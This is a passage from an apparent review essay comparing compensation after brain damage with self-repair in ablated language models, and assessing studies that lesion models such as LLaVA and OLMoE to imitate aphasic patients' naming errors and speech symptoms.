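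Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Network resilience in the aging brain*, looked for compensation over time in 63 older people. Their brains shrank continuously over six years, but the efficiency of their functional networks, a measure of how directly activity links different regions, stayed almost the same between two scans four years apart (0.637 and 0.647). Efficiency tended to fall in people who started high and rise in those who started low, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the brain restoring its balance. But unusually high and low measurements tend to move towards the average on a second test anyway, so this convergence is weak evidence of adaptation.

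Reserve also complicates the adjustments for age and education described earlier. If older or less educated people compensate less, the same damage lowers their scores more. Suppose it lowers scores by 2 points at age 60 and 6 points at age 80. In a model with a single slope for damage, the estimated effect will fall somewhere between the two, depending on the participants' ages. Two studies could then disagree about whether a tract matters even if both had adjusted for age correctly.

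### Two errors about the damaged region

Suppose that region A performs a task and that region C plays no part in it, but can learn to perform it within a year if A is gone. Ignoring diaschisis, patients would do as follows:

| Region A | Region C | First days | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | pass | pass |
| damaged | intact | fail | pass |
| intact | damaged | pass | pass |
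| damaged | damaged | fail | fail |

A researcher who tests patients a year after damage to region A alone will find no deficit and may conclude that A is dispensable, even though A performed the function by itself before the damage.

The opposite error arises when the researcher looks only at patients with damage to A and asks why some of them never recovered. Those patients always have damage to C as well, so a map of lasting deficits in this group would mark C as the critical region, although C had nothing to do with the task in the healthy brain. The lasting deficits do show that compensation failed, but the map puts the original function in the wrong place. The results after a year would be the same if A and C had been interchangeable from the start, so only the early tests distinguish the two cases.

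Real evidence of failed compensation is harder to obtain. *Comparative Analysis of Brain Coping Mechanisms in Small Left-Hemisphere Lesions* compared patients whose small gliomas had caused symptoms with patients whose gliomas doctors had found by chance. The groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, education or handedness, and tumour volume did not explain the difference between them either. Brain activity suggested that the patients without symptoms had compensated successfully, partly in the opposite hemisphere, and that the others had not. But both groups named objects well, and the difference in activity appeared only in a finer analysis than the standard test, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

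Compensation can also produce a misleading dissociation. According to *Neuroplasticity*, a review of glioma research, higher functions such as visuospatial attention have more potential for reorganisation than basic ones such as movement. If a lesion impairs both and only attention recovers, tests done after that recovery will make the region look specialised for movement.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

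Kevin Wang and other interpretability researchers ran into the first of these errors in 2022, while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. They found three attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. Removing all three did surprisingly little harm, because other heads, the "backup name movers", contributed more than before. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs after the ablation reduced the lead by a further 0.57, so they were doing part of the task.

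Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could make the network able to work without any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

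McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the model's top answer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward layers that normally reduce the top answer's score reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a component can be important even if ablating it has little effect, and that the more important components may even be the ones whose removal has the least effect.

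### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They start from a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the raw score of the correct next token. If nothing else reacted, removing the head would reduce the score by that amount. Any difference is self-repair:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

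For example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the direct effect by −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network offset 60% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time from several models, including Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens. Removing many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

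They identified two mechanisms. The first is the normalisation before the output. Removing a head usually makes the running sum smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows, as in the earlier example with the vector (3, 4). If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

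Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

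McGrath and colleagues had seen the second mechanism in whole feed-forward layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to small sets of neurons. Suppose that a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and self-repair is 0.7. The neurons that did this changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

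### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that seem to step in after an ablation were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it only compares the model with and without the component. A part that switches on when the component fails would contribute more after the ablation, but so would a part that always responds in proportion to changes in the component's signal. To distinguish them, one has to weaken that signal gradually.

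Ahmad and colleagues did this with statements that a model had to judge true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Let a be a component's value on one statement, a′ its value on the partner and m the midpoint between them. For any value v that a researcher puts in the component's place, the dose is

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the component its partner's value.

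Every kind of ablation then corresponds to some dose, though the researcher has rarely chosen it. The invented component from earlier outputs 4 for plural subjects and 6 for singular ones. Replacing the output with the mean, 5, is a dose of 0 for every sentence. Replacing it with zero is a dose of 2(0 − 5)/(4 − 6) = 5 for plural sentences and 2(0 − 5)/(6 − 4) = −5 for singular ones. Zero ablation amplifies the signal fivefold in the plural half of the sentences and reverses it at five times its strength in the singular half.

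The researchers studied versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They changed the dose in these core neurons and measured how much other directions contributed. A direction's contribution, E, is the amount by which the lead of the right verdict shrinks when the direction takes the value it has on the partner statement, with the core held at dose λ for both statements. They found that

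E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. If γ is negative, the direction contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the direction passes on the core's signal, so weakening the core also shrinks the direction's contribution, which adds to the damage.

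For one neuron in Mistral, own is −0.393 and γ is −0.398. In the intact model it contributes −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.79, so it works against the right verdict. It contributes −0.39 at a dose of 0 and almost exactly 0 at a dose of −1. The rise of 0.40 between the intact model and a dose of 0 means that the neuron opposes the right verdict less, but someone who looked only at the difference might think it had started to support that verdict.

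Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 directions that the core could affect and that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood. They count 68 of these, including 52 counterweights, as following the law. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed significance. A direction counted if its slope differed reliably from zero, even if it did not lie close to a straight line. The researchers got better evidence for the line by fitting it to three doses and then predicting two others. It explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model. A gentle curve did even better, so the law is a good approximation but not exact.

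Two further results suggest that γ is a property of the trained network rather than of the experiment. The size of γ correlates with how closely a direction's input weights align with the core's output (between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models), and this alignment can be calculated without running the model. But the alignment doesn't predict γ's sign, and it correlates about equally well with the direction's effect in the intact model. The researchers also repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with the sentences about Mary and John. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were among the original backup name movers.

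### One cause or several?

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the noise that Rushing and Nanda found could come partly from the ablations. A substitute value taken from a random prompt gives a random dose of ablation, so even perfectly regular compensation would seem erratic. This is plausible for true and false statements, which form natural pairs, but ordinary text rarely has such a counterpart, so it is less clear what the dose would be for most of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda used.

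The results also don't rule out normalisation as a separate cause. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5% of the change in a direction's contribution. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 30%, because theirs covers three neurons, one from each of three models, in experiments that swapped values rather than deleting them. Swapping doesn't necessarily make the running sum smaller, and they state that their result doesn't carry over to deletion.

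The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, beyond which the response levels off. Many ordinary ablations give doses outside this range. Replacing one of the name movers in GPT-2 small with its mean did so for 40% of the prompt pairs. The main experiment covers one task and one position in the text, and the researchers chose directions whose meaning they could read from the weights. A high proportion of these directions follow the law, but that doesn't show how much of all self-repair they account for. Ahmad and colleagues also concede that some components may become active only after an ablation.

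*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backup name movers as dormant in this sense, but its figures fit the other view at least as well. These heads already contributed a total of 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew step by step as the researchers removed more of the name movers. If removing all three name movers is a dose of 0, the law reproduces the totals with own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11. That proves little, because a line can be fitted to any two values. The example also shows that a counterweight can support the right answer, since these heads did so from the start and the name movers reduced their support.

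The newest study divides self-repair into parts instead of looking for one law. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name and split the result as follows:

harm = direct loss − released suppression − response of other components − change from normalisation

Released suppression comes from heads that normally push down whatever name the model is about to predict. When the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the model offset 0.97 of the loss. Released suppression supplied 0.32, other components 0.51 and normalisation 0.14. Released suppression fits Ahmad and colleagues' account well, since the suppression was there before the ablation. The contribution from other components could also come largely from counterweights, because it includes every remaining head and feed-forward layer, but nobody has measured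 how these respond to graded doses. Normalisation needs a different explanation. The evidence therefore supports standing opposition as a major cause of self-repair, though probably not the only one.

Gupta and colleagues also found that self-repair depends on model size. They compared six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. For a direct loss of 0.5, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, offset about 0.55 and so performed slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, offset only about 0.12. One reason is that the small model had about 1.1 points of suppression to release, while the large one had 0.2. The large model still had working backups, since holding them at their normal outputs in a separate test raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88. A single ablation would have made the retrieval heads look useless in the small model and important in the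 large one, although they had contributed equally in both.

Other tasks may involve less self-repair. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things, then searched for backups. It found no compact set of connections that could replace the circuit, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

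### Relearning and recalculation

Compensation in the brain differs from compensation in a model mainly because the brain changes. Patients form new connections, practise and adopt new strategies over weeks, months or years. In the ablation experiments, the model runs once with fixed weights, so it does not learn to compensate. A second run with the same ablation gives the same result, and the compensation disappears as soon as the researcher restores the component.

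These experiments therefore have no counterpart to the contrast between slow and sudden damage. A researcher can reduce a component's signal in steps, but each step is a separate experiment on the same network, so the order makes no difference. A patient may still speak normally after losing tissue over ten years, but develop aphasia after losing the same tissue in an afternoon. To imitate this, a researcher would have to keep training the network while removing parts of it. In a computational model by Keidel and colleagues, which *Neuroplasticity* mentions, strokes and slow gliomas led to different patterns of reorganisation.

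Diaschisis roughly corresponds to what Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, where intact components do worse because of an ablation. Unlike diaschisis, which can fade while the lesion remains, downstream breakage persists as long as the ablation and the input stay the same.

The nearest biological parallel to a counterweight would be a pathway that another region normally suppresses and that becomes active as soon as that region is lost. This may be part of what happens when inactive pathways come into use after damage. Even so, finding such a pathway in patients would not make it more likely that a particular head in Pythia has a backup, because the network around that head was shaped by different training on a different task. Similarly, finding a neuron in Mistral that stops opposing a verdict does not help a neurologist predict whether a stroke patient will speak again. In both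 kinds of compensation, performance falls by less than the lost part contributed, but many unrelated mechanisms can produce that result.

Researchers can also correct for compensation much more easily in a network than in a patient. In a network, they can hold the later components at their normal values and measure the ablation's effect without any response from those components. With a patient, they have to infer the size of the compensation from a recovery that may also reflect fading diaschisis. When researchers compare the errors of a damaged language model with those of patients who had strokes years ago, they are comparing a network that has had no chance to adapt with brains that have been adapting since the stroke.

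## How closely do damaged networks resemble patients?

How closely a damaged network resembles a patient depends on what researchers compare. When naming pictures, a damaged model may invent as many words as a patient but for different pictures. It may also tell one story like a patient, then answer the next question in gibberish. Most of the comparisons were published in 2026. They use people with aphasia, usually after a stroke, and range from counts of naming errors to ratings of longer texts.

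### From errors to predicted lesions

Fridriksson and colleagues used two tests. In one, patients name pictures. In the other, they complete sentences or answer short questions, ten items in all. The final samples contained 214 patients for naming and 184 for sentence completion, all with chronic aphasia after a stroke in the left hemisphere. The researchers described each patient by an error profile, the proportions of the different kinds of error. For each of 24 brain regions, they then fitted a linear regression:

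damage in the region = constant + sum of (weight × proportion of each kind of error)

They tested these regressions on patients left out of the fitting. Damage was most predictable in the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a white matter tract. R² there was 0.26 for naming and 0.21 for sentence completion, so the errors left about three quarters of the variation in damage unexplained.

Next they damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model with 13 billion parameters that accepts both images and text. They chose one of its 40 layers, a share of the units in that layer and a noise level σ. Each affected weight w became

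w′ = w × (1 + ε)

where ε is a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. They describe 7,200 combinations of layer, share and noise level. They discarded damaged models that made almost no errors, almost never answered or made nearly all their errors of one kind, which left 1,987 for naming and 2,228 for sentence completion.

The comparison with patients had four steps:

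1. Enter the damaged model's error profile into the regressions to get a predicted lesion.
2. Find the five patients with the most similar error profiles and average their real lesions.
3. Correlate the predicted lesion with this average across the 24 regions.
4. Repeat the third step with random groups of five patients.

The predicted lesion was closer to the lesions of error-matched patients than to those of random patients in 67.1% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence completion conditions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Matching on errors raised the correlation by an average of 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. The median gain for naming was 0.073, so in some naming conditions the correlation must have been much lower for matched patients than for random ones.

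The reported p-values, which are below 10⁻²³, exaggerate the certainty because the test treats the conditions as independent, although many differ by only one step of noise and all use the same patients. The regressions also come from the same patients who supply the matched lesions, so an error profile from any source might produce some agreement.

Fridriksson and colleagues also compared the 200 damaged models most prone to errors of meaning with the 200 most prone to errors of sound. In patients, errors of meaning are associated with damage to the ventral stream, a lower route through the temporal lobe, and errors of sound with damage to the dorsal stream, an upper route. The predictions for the models followed the same pattern. The difference in predicted damage between the two streams shifted by 2.7 percentage points for naming and 5.6 for sentence completion. The researchers acknowledge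 that the regressions may simply have carried this pattern over from the patient data. Two of them, including Fridriksson, have ownership interests in companies that hold patents related to the method.

### Matching individual patients

A more direct approach is to look for damage that gives the model the same mix of answers as a particular patient. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, tried this with 278 stroke patients who had named 175 pictures. The group, which overlaps with Fridriksson's, used the same model and the same kind of noise. On average, patients named 82.7 pictures correctly and failed to respond to 38.4. The rest of their answers fell into five categories, shown here with examples from the damaged model:

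| Category | Picture | Model's answer | Patients' average, out of 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic error | peas | corn | 7.3 |
| Sound-alike word | pear | pair | 20.3 |
| Mixed (meaning and sound) | pen | pencil | 1.6 |
| Unrelated word | tractor | ideas | 10.7 |
| Invented word | tractor | sassd | 14.0 |

The researchers tried 4,000 settings, combining 40 layers, ten shares of units and ten noise levels. They ran each setting 50 times with different random units and noise. The intact model could name only 158 of the 175 pictures, so they used those and scaled the counts up to 175. A run matched a patient on a category if its count was within a tolerance based on how much people's scores vary when they take the test twice. At least one run matched six or more of the seven categories for 97.8% of the patients, and all seven for 79.5%.

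These figures describe the best of 200,000 runs for each patient. Yang and colleagues also took each patient's best setting and calculated the median result of its 50 runs. By this measure, only 55.8% of patients had a match in at least six categories, so runs with the same layer, share and noise level often give different results.

The tolerance is also wide for some categories. It was about 23 answers for invented words, while patients invented 14 words on average, so a model that never invented a word would match many patients in that category.

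To test whether the model combines errors as patients do, Yang and colleagues drew five of its settings at random and counted the patients who matched at least one of them in six categories. On average, 34.9% of patients did, compared with 25.8% for five artificial profiles, a ratio of 1.35. When a match required only five categories, the model's settings did no better than the artificial profiles (62.7% against 63.4%).

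The meaning of the 1.35 depends on how the researchers made the artificial profiles, and their two descriptions conflict. According to the main text, they drew the count for each category independently, which would remove every link between categories. Part of the advantage could then arise because real counts always add up to 175, while independent draws usually do not. According to the supplement, they drew from a normal distribution with the same correlations between categories as the real profiles. In that case, something other than those correlations must explain the advantage.

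The matches are weak evidence of which part of the model resembles a patient's damaged region. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 20 of the random draws, restricting the noise to the units that responded most selectively during naming. By the median measure, 58.3% of patients had a match in six categories, compared with 59.4% when the noise could affect any unit in the layer.

Damage to different layers can also produce similar profiles. For six patients, the researchers compared the setting with the best single run to the setting with the best median. Both settings reproduced at least six categories, but for every patient they involved different layers. For example, noise in 10% of the units in layer 10 matched one patient's profile, and so did noise in 30% of the units in layer 34.

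The clearest mismatch is in sound-alike errors, such as "pair" for "pear". These made up at most about 8.4% of the model's answers when half the units in its most susceptible layer were noisy, compared with about 38% of answers from patients who mainly make this kind of error. Four of the six patients whom no run matched in six categories belonged to this group. Yang and colleagues explain that the model does not look up words by their sound, so damage is more likely to produce strings of letters that resemble the target than real words that do.

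### Do they fail on the same pictures?

A model can match a patient's counts exactly and still fail on completely different pictures. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares errors picture by picture. It uses 1,007 naming-test sessions from 88 stroke patients and about 37 million answers from LLaVA under the same range of damage. For each category of answer, it ranks the pictures by how often patients gave that kind of answer, does the same for the model, and correlates the two rankings.

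They also made predictions from the model's design. LLaVA writes tokens and has no separate stage for selecting and ordering speech sounds, so errors from choosing among word meanings should occur on the same pictures as in patients, but errors from assembling sounds should not. This time they divided invented words into those that resemble the target, such as "sheeb" for "sheep", and those that do not.

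| Category | Predicted agreement | Correlation across pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | 0.498 |
| Unrelated word | yes | 0.435 |
| No response | open | 0.419 |
| Mixed error | yes | 0.407 |
| Invented word resembling the target | open | 0.347 |
| Semantic error | yes | 0.322 |
| Sound-alike word | no | 0.112 |
| Invented word not resembling the target | no | 0.084 |

As predicted, the first six correlations are significant and the last two are not. But the theory was compatible with any result for the two open categories, and the group already knew from its earlier study that the model rarely produces sound-alike words. The result for invented words that do not resemble the target is more informative. Damaged models produce many of these, but for different pictures than the patients do.

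The agreement in the other categories is moderate, since a correlation of 0.5 means the two rankings share about a quarter of their variance. Some pictures, such as the stethoscope and the microscope, were hard for both patients and model, perhaps partly because their names are uncommon. When both failed, they tended to make different errors. Excluding failures to respond, the patients' most common error did not match the model's on any picture.

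Yang and colleagues argue that the damage creates the agreement, because the correlation for correct answers was only 0.134 in the intact model. But the intact model names about 90% of the pictures correctly, so it makes too few errors for a strong correlation to appear. The damage may only have revealed that some pictures were already harder than others.

The paper contradicts itself about which patients the model resembles best. It reports a correlation of about −0.75 between patients' language scores and the quality of the best match. Higher scores mean milder aphasia, so this implies that the model fits severe cases better, but the text concludes that it fits them worse. The model also fits recovery poorly. Among 68 patients with at least four sessions, the noise level that best matched them did not fall significantly as their naming improved.

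Four smaller models, each with 7 billion parameters, were also worse at naming the pictures that patients found hard to name, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.27, so this agreement is not limited to one model. It is not known whether the smaller models also show the contrast between the categories in the table.

### Symptoms in longer texts

Naming tests allow only one word per answer. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, used the Text Aphasia Battery, which tests connected text, comprehension and repetition and checks each response for 21 symptoms. They lesioned five models of about a billion parameters each, every time setting 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. This produced 112,426 outputs. For comparison, they took 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech, with 1,000 from people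 with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored both sets.

Every symptom appeared somewhere in the damaged models, but in very different proportions:

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
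| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Each column includes some undamaged speakers or models, so the figures understate the effects of damage. Part of the difference in repetition is probably because the models always chose the most probable next token, which makes loops more likely. When Roll and colleagues let the models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities and penalised repetition, the loops became less prominent.

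Symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a smaller set of texts scored by speech-language experts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. Fifty of 306 human texts met a simple rule for recognising the classical syndromes, while none of the 255 model outputs did. Roll and colleagues found individual lesions whose symptoms resembled one type of aphasia more than another, but they consider the differences much larger than the similarities.

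The method did distinguish between parts of the models. Damage to feed-forward layers led to more vague, formulaic and off-topic answers, while damage to attention led to relatively more problems with sound and fluency. The researchers measured the difference as

distance = √(sum over symptoms of (difference in symptom rate)²)

The distance was 3.73 percentage points on average, and 8.05 when the researchers removed a matrix completely. These differences are small compared with the 43.4% of outputs that contained loops, but they appeared in all five models and remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms. Damage can therefore show that two parts of a model differ, even if its effects do not look much like aphasia.

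Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the number of symptoms by 81% but barely changed their relative proportions. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. The contrast between attention and feed-forward parts returned only when the researchers damaged several layers at once.

### Imitating a type of aphasia

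Other researchers start with a type of aphasia and look for network components whose loss produces it. In the traditional description, people with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and with broken grammar but convey some meaning, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 feed-forward parts, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. The researchers disabled one expert at a time and tested the model on grammar and on judging whether sentences have similar meanings. They then disabled groups of experts that mattered for grammar to imitate Broca's aphasia, and groups that mattered for meaning to imitate Wernicke's. They report that the outputs closely resembled patients' speech and that imitating Broca's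 aphasia required more widespread damage. When they retrained only the intact experts, the model recovered some of its abilities. The researchers assumed that Broca's aphasia is a loss of grammar and Wernicke's a loss of meaning, so their experiment can't test whether that division is right.

The group chose its targets differently in a later study. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, trained OLMoE and a similar model without experts, OLMo, on transcripts from patients with each type of aphasia. They summed this quantity over the steps of training and over all the weights in a component:

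contribution = |gradient × weight|

The gradient shows how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the model's fit to the transcripts. The researchers then scrambled up to 2% of the components, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and gave the models a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test. The test's overall score runs from 0 to 100, and anything below 93.8 is classed as aphasia. The intact models scored about 94 to 95. Scores fell as the damage grew, and fell more when the researchers scrambled the chosen components than when they scrambled the same number at random.

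This comparison with random damage is good evidence that the chosen components matter for the test, but not that the models developed a particular type of aphasia, because the overall score measures severity. OLMo ended with similarly low scores under both kinds of targeted damage. Wang and colleagues used a classifier to distinguish Broca-like from Wernicke-like text. It assigned 80% to 95% of the outputs to the intended type, but those outputs came from the models trained on patients' transcripts. The paper includes only a few answers from the models with scrambled components, such as OLMoE with Broca-targeted damage answering "Yes" to "How are you today?"

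*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tests the type directly. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise healthy speech, three classes of aphasic speech and "model scrambles", meaning the kind of gibberish that only machines produce. They needed the last class because experts had judged that earlier methods of damaging models mostly produced such gibberish. They then searched for attention heads whose removal changed a model's version of the Cinderella story, or its instructions for making a sandwich, into the intended kind of speech:

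1. Remove each head alone and rank the heads by how probable the target class becomes.
2. Remove heads together in that order until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Put back every head that the effect does not need.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of 11 models, two tasks and three targets. For example, removing 101 heads from Llama-2-13B reduced its Cinderella story to fragments, although its output still included a claim to know the story. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the answers from damaged models. In a comparison on seven models, this search reached the target in 38 of 42 cases, while a method that looks for damage that makes the output resemble patients' transcripts reached it in two.

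The type of aphasia these lesions produced did not persist across prompts. When the researchers gave the damaged models the other story task and further prompts, the intended type appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The models' language had still deteriorated, and they answered a median of 4 out of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 before the damage. The search seems to have found heads that, when damaged, made one particular answer look like the intended type of aphasia, whereas a patient with Broca's aphasia speaks haltingly whatever the story.

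Adding a direction to an intact model imitated patients more convincingly. The researchers took the model's average internal state while it read patients' transcripts, subtracted its average state while it read healthy people's, and added the difference as the model wrote. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered towards it, and in only 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. The method involves no lesion, however. It shows that the model can represent how patients speak, which it could have learned from text by or about them, but it doesn't show which components normally prevent the model from speaking that way.

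### Which layer causes which errors?

Studies agree only in part on where damage to a model causes a given error, which weakens the case that a damaged model's resemblance to patients reveals how the model is organised. Fridriksson and colleagues found that early layers of LLaVA were relatively robust. In the study by Yang and colleagues that matched individual patients, the same model was most vulnerable in its early layers. On average, it named 20.2% of the pictures correctly after damage to the first layer and 71.9% after damage to the last.

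The studies differ less about semantic errors, which were most common after damage to about layers 8 to 20 in the first study and 17 to 29 in the second. Fridriksson and colleagues included much weaker noise and may have applied it to fewer kinds of weights, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Roll and colleagues also found that early layers mattered most in their smaller models, and that damage to the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. Symptoms related to meaning and grammar came mainly from damage to the first half, while problems with sound and fluency peaked when the damage was about 60% of the way through. In LLaVA, by contrast, noise in the last quarter of the layers caused many invented words.

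In the picture-by-picture comparison, the model's correct answers agreed best with patients' after damage to layer 22, but its semantic errors agreed best after damage to layer 35. These layers differ from those in the earlier results, but the findings need not conflict, because damage to one layer may cause the most semantic errors while damage to another causes them on the same pictures as in patients. Still, a researcher trying to identify the layer that corresponds to a patient's damaged region would get a different answer from each measure.

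### Deletion, noise and real injury

These researchers also disagree about what a realistic lesion is. Fridriksson, Yang and their colleagues add noise, Roll and colleagues set weights to zero, and Wang and colleagues replace them with random values. In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang and colleagues argue against zeros because damaged brain regions often remain active, whereas a zeroed expert sends no signals. They chose random values of moderate size so that the expert would keep sending signals but lose what it had learned.

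In their study of individual patients, Yang and colleagues also compared noise with two kinds of deletion, using 81 patients. The figures are averages over several random draws:

| Damage | Patients matched in at least six categories | Patients matched in all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 80.7% | 36.5% |
| Deletion, first version | 56.2% | 26.5% |
| Deletion, second version | 54.2% | 6.7% |

The researchers conclude that noise is the better imitation because it degrades the model gradually. But the comparison gave noise an advantage. All three methods used the same grid of settings, including 11 noise levels, and the noise level should make no difference to a weight that is zero, so the search had far more distinct kinds of noise than of deletion to choose from. The difference between the two kinds of deletion is also puzzling, because the researchers describe both as setting weights to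 zero.

Deletion sets weights to zero, whereas this noise makes them larger on average. A weight w that becomes w × (1 + ε) has an average squared size of w² × (1 + σ²), so its typical size grows by a factor of √(1 + σ²). At σ = 1.5, in the middle of the range that Yang and colleagues used, this factor is 1.8. About a quarter of the affected weights also change sign, because ε falls below −1 about a quarter of the time. The damaged layer therefore adds strong, misleading signals to the running sum that later layers use. This may be why noise in a single layer can ruin naming in a 13-billion-parameter model, while deletion in a single layer had no detectable effect in Roll and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter one. The models and tests also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

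Real injury to nerve fibres often leaves them partly working. After a head injury or in some degenerative diseases, swellings form along axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to the next. A swollen axon may still transmit signals, but fewer get through. In 2016 Bethany Lusch and colleagues simulated such damage in convolutional networks that classify images, using measurements of real swellings to decide how much to weaken the connections. The networks made some mistakes that seemed human, but the same amount of damage could have very different effects depending on which connections it hit, so the total damage would have been a poor guide to any one network's performance.

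In 2018 Charles Delahunt and colleagues applied the same kind of injury to a detailed simulation of a moth's sense of smell. They found that deleting neurons predicted the effects of the swellings poorly. To see why the two can differ, suppose that a circuit chooses between two odours by comparing the signals from two neurons, 10 and 8. Swellings that halve both signals leave 5 and 4, so the circuit still makes the right choice. Deleting the first neuron leaves 0 and 8, which reverses the choice, even though both injuries remove about half of the total signal. The simulation was not compared with patients, but it gives a reason to doubt that deletion can stand in for an injury that weakens many fibres.

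### Comparisons with diffuse damage

White matter hyperintensities also weaken many connections at once. In the aphasia studies, researchers mostly damaged one layer or a chosen set of components, which is closer to a focal stroke. Slightly weakening connections throughout the model would better match diffuse damage, and researchers would need to compare the resulting pattern of errors with that of patients who have such damage.

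In 2022 Changye Li and colleagues compared a damaged network with the language of real patients. They artificially degraded GPT-2, called the result GPT-D, and measured how well the intact and degraded models predicted descriptions of a picture by people with Alzheimer's disease and by healthy people. The ratio of the two models' perplexities helped distinguish the groups, and the text GPT-D generated had some features of the language of people with dementia. Alzheimer's disease affects much of the brain, so this is a comparison with diffuse damage. But the study examined only the patients' language and did not relate any part of the model to the location of damage in their brains.

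Nobody appears to have tested whether a damaged language model reproduces the slower processing and weaker executive functioning that go with white matter hyperintensities. Processing speed would be especially hard to compare, because a standard language model does the same amount of computation for each token whether or not its weights are damaged.

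## Would agreement with patients support an ablation-based attribution?

So far, damaged models resemble patients only in part. Better studies might find a closer match, but even a close match would support a functional attribution only through an argument like this:

1. Damage to component X makes the model err like patients with damage to brain region R.
2. In people, region R performs function F.
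3. Therefore X performs F in the model.

The conclusion doesn't follow without further assumptions, and the value of the match depends on how plausible those assumptions are.

### The case for using patients

Researchers who ablate a language model usually measure the harm with benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers. Fridriksson and colleagues object that a benchmark measures only what its designers chose to include. Some models keep their scores on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, after losing 40% of their layers, although their predictions of ordinary text get steadily worse as they lose layers. Either the missing layers contributed nothing to understanding language or MMLU doesn't measure that understanding, and adding more benchmarks won't determine which is true.

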